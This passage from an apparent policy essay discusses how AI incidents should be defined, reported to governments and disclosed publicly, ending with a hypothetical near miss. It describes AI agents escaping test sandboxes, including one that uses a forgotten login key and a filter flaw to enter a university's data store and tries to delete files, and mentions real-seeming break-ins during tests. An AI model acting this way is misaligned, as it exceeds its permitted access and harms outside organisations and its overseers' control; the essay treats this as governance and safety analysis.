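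Whatever its scope, a reporting rule has to define clearly what must be reported. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers exploited vague rules during investigations by the US road safety regulator. The carmakers denied that defects existed or affected safety, and one later recalled cars for a fault it had disputed. Arnold and Llerena see a similar weakness in the deception rule of the state AI laws, because a developer may need an investigation to find out whether the rule applies.

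They would instead require reports of information likely to change the government's or public's view of the risk, such as an unexpected ability or a failed safeguard. A company could still argue that it had expected the behaviour. SAFE's draft is easier to apply. For example, members would have to report an AI system that enters an outside system without authorisation or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects something is wrong. This would apply even if the AI system believed it was in a simulation, as several of Anthropic's models did.

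In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system does not pose an unacceptable danger. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. For example, if a developer claimed that its model could not help an ordinary programmer break into a realistic network, and a programmer did so with the model's help in an authorised exercise, the developer would have to report it even though nobody was harmed.

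This definition includes near misses without an endless list of triggers. But the developer writes the claims, so it could make them narrow enough to avoid reports unless the agency reviewed the document first. Ortega's proposal also covers only publicly released systems, and most of the break-ins in 2026 happened during tests. Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use, which now looks essential.

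### Sending reports to the government

Ortega proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the model and the company's documents, and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. He draws these elements from US rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous biological agents.

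The accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island followed a failure to act on known dangers. The power to require improvements addresses this failure. GovAI similarly wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and officials to check that companies have made the changes they promised.

The strongest objection is that a national-security agency may suppress what it learns. US weapon designers struggled for years to get the armed services to act on secret warnings, and a defence agency that relied on a model might be just as reluctant to withdraw it. Arnold and Llerena think reports are much less useful if they are held by an agency with limited authority. They also say outside experts asked valuable questions about the Hugging Face breach within days, including how hard the test environment was to escape and what instructions the agents had received.

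Under Ortega's plan, other developers would receive the agency's instructions, so they could still learn from failures even if the records stayed secret. But outsiders could not tell whether the agency had acted. Publishing the instructions would largely solve this, as the NRC showed when it posted its bulletin about Byron.

Governments may also need to tell each other about AI incidents. Delo reports that the US and China agreed in September to create a channel for this. Their agreement resembles the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents. But neither government yet receives enough information from its own companies to make the channel useful.

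### Separate systems and public lessons

Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning and accountability, which could duplicate each other's work. They note that 22 US federal agencies had at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements between them, some covering the same events. Reporting is simpler for emergencies such as chemical spills and rail accidents, because the US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes the report and sends it to the right agencies. An AI centre could do the same while keeping a company's confidential analysis out of the regulator's enforcement file.

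Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that turn models into products. They would choose which systems to cover based on their autonomy, their tools and the setting in which people use them, rather than the computing power used to train them. The practical objection is that a small agency could not investigate complaints from millions of users. Matias and Zhang propose infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, common standards, and strong rules on investigators' conflicts of interest. An agency would still have to leave most minor cases to companies and look for patterns in the totals.

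Under Accascina's disclosure rule, reports should be confidential and lessons public. Any exception should be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it would not make the final decision on publication.

Two objections to publication remain. A lesson detailed enough to be useful may also help people misuse the technology, and engineers may say less if they expect the public to read their words. Accascina's rule answers both objections only if someone separates the lesson from the technical instructions and from the engineers' testimony. Because there are so few frontier developers, naming the company and protecting its staff would also be more realistic than trying to hide the identities of both.

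### One near miss in four records

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased agent that maintains software. A filter is supposed to limit the test computer to one approved website. The agent finds a login key that an engineer left in a file, gets through the filter by exploiting an unknown flaw, and uses the key to enter a university's data store. It tries to delete old files to make room for its own, but the deletion fails because the key permits only reading. An employee notices the intrusion the next morning, and the university has lost nothing.

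SAFE's draft already divides disclosure into stages. Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, send the exchange a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days "when appropriate", and describe their repairs within 90 days. The draft would be stronger without "when appropriate" and with a technical annex for later release.

On the day of discovery, the developer would tell the university which key the agent used, when it entered and which files it opened. The developer would also describe the flaw to the filter's manufacturer. The university could then cancel the key and check its own records, and the manufacturer could start fixing the flaw, without waiting for an explanation of the agent's behaviour.

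The confidential report would begin as a short statement and grow as the investigation continued. Arnold and Llerena recommend this approach when a full report would interfere with the response. The final version would contain the agent's instructions, each step it took, its tools and permissions, and what employees knew at each point. *Beyond Predictable Paths* adds the agent's memory and any messages it exchanged with other agents, because a failure can develop over many steps.

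All this depends on the company keeping its records. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but in August 2026 Anthropic found an incident that had happened that January. A company that deleted its logs at the six-month minimum might have found nothing. The report also needs protection. Experts consulted for *Beyond Predictable Paths* warned that reports could leak and that attackers could target the reporting system, so the company should remove working keys and the university's private data before sending the report.

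The public account, published within 30 days, would describe how an agent used a forgotten key and a flaw in a network filter to enter an outside system. It would also report that the company now searches test computers for keys and stops any test in which an agent contacts an unapproved address. It should include the dates of the event, its discovery and the notice to the university, and whether staff had seen earlier signs. Other developers could start looking for forgotten keys the day the account was published.

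The developer would release the annex with the exact steps after the manufacturer repaired the filter and customers had time to install the update. The limit on withholding it might be 90 days, and an independent reviewer would decide on any extension.

| Reader | Can learn | Cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| The university, on the first day | What the agent touched and which key to cancel | Why the agent did it, or whether it entered other organisations |
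| The confidential recipient, from the first week | The full sequence, what staff knew, and whether other companies have had similar failures | What the company left out, unless the recipient can inspect the logs |
| The public and other developers, by day 30 | The cause, the remedy and how long detection took | How to reproduce the flaw, or what individual engineers told investigators |
| Researchers, after the repair | How to test other agents and filters for the same weakness | The contents of the university's files, or the engineers' names |

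The university could still sue under this arrangement, so the company's lawyers might press for a vague public account. The recipient of the full confidential report could limit this by checking the public account against it and demanding corrections. The recipient would also need a duty to publish even when every developer had already received a private warning, so that it could not drop public notices as the NRC once did.
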